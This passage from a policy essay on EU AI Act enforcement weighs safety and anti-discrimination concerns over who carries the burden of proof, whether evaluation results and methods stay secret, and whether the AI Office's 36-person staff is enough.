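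Safety researchers tend to want the developer to carry this burden when a mistake could be irreversible. Rights groups could ask for the same treatment, but a developer can't show that a general-purpose model is fair in every possible use. A rule could reasonably require the developer to show this for a few uses that are both common and serious, such as hiring. Someone would then have to choose those uses and how large a gap to allow, and these choices would decide many cases in advance.

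The two concerns conflict over secrecy because they require different people to see the same evidence. Publishing a method for making a pathogen could cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent, but keeping error rates secret protects the company that made the errors, as SCHUFA's customers found for years. Regulators could publish results and withhold methods, but then outsiders could not check the results. Companies would also have an incentive to describe ordinary trade secrets as security risks.

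Finally, every shared rule needs officials to apply it. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). If they divided their time equally among 15 developers and the Code's four compulsory risks, each risk at each company would get about 0.6 of a person. Adding discrimination as a fifth risk would reduce that to just under 0.5. Eight AI safety think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026), which would allow about two people per risk at each company, even with discrimination included.

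AI Founders expects such a small team to act mainly on complaints. That would serve neither community well, because the harms they worry about often produce no complaint in time. A larger AI Office would not solve this problem on its own, because national authorities will supervise most hiring tools. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.
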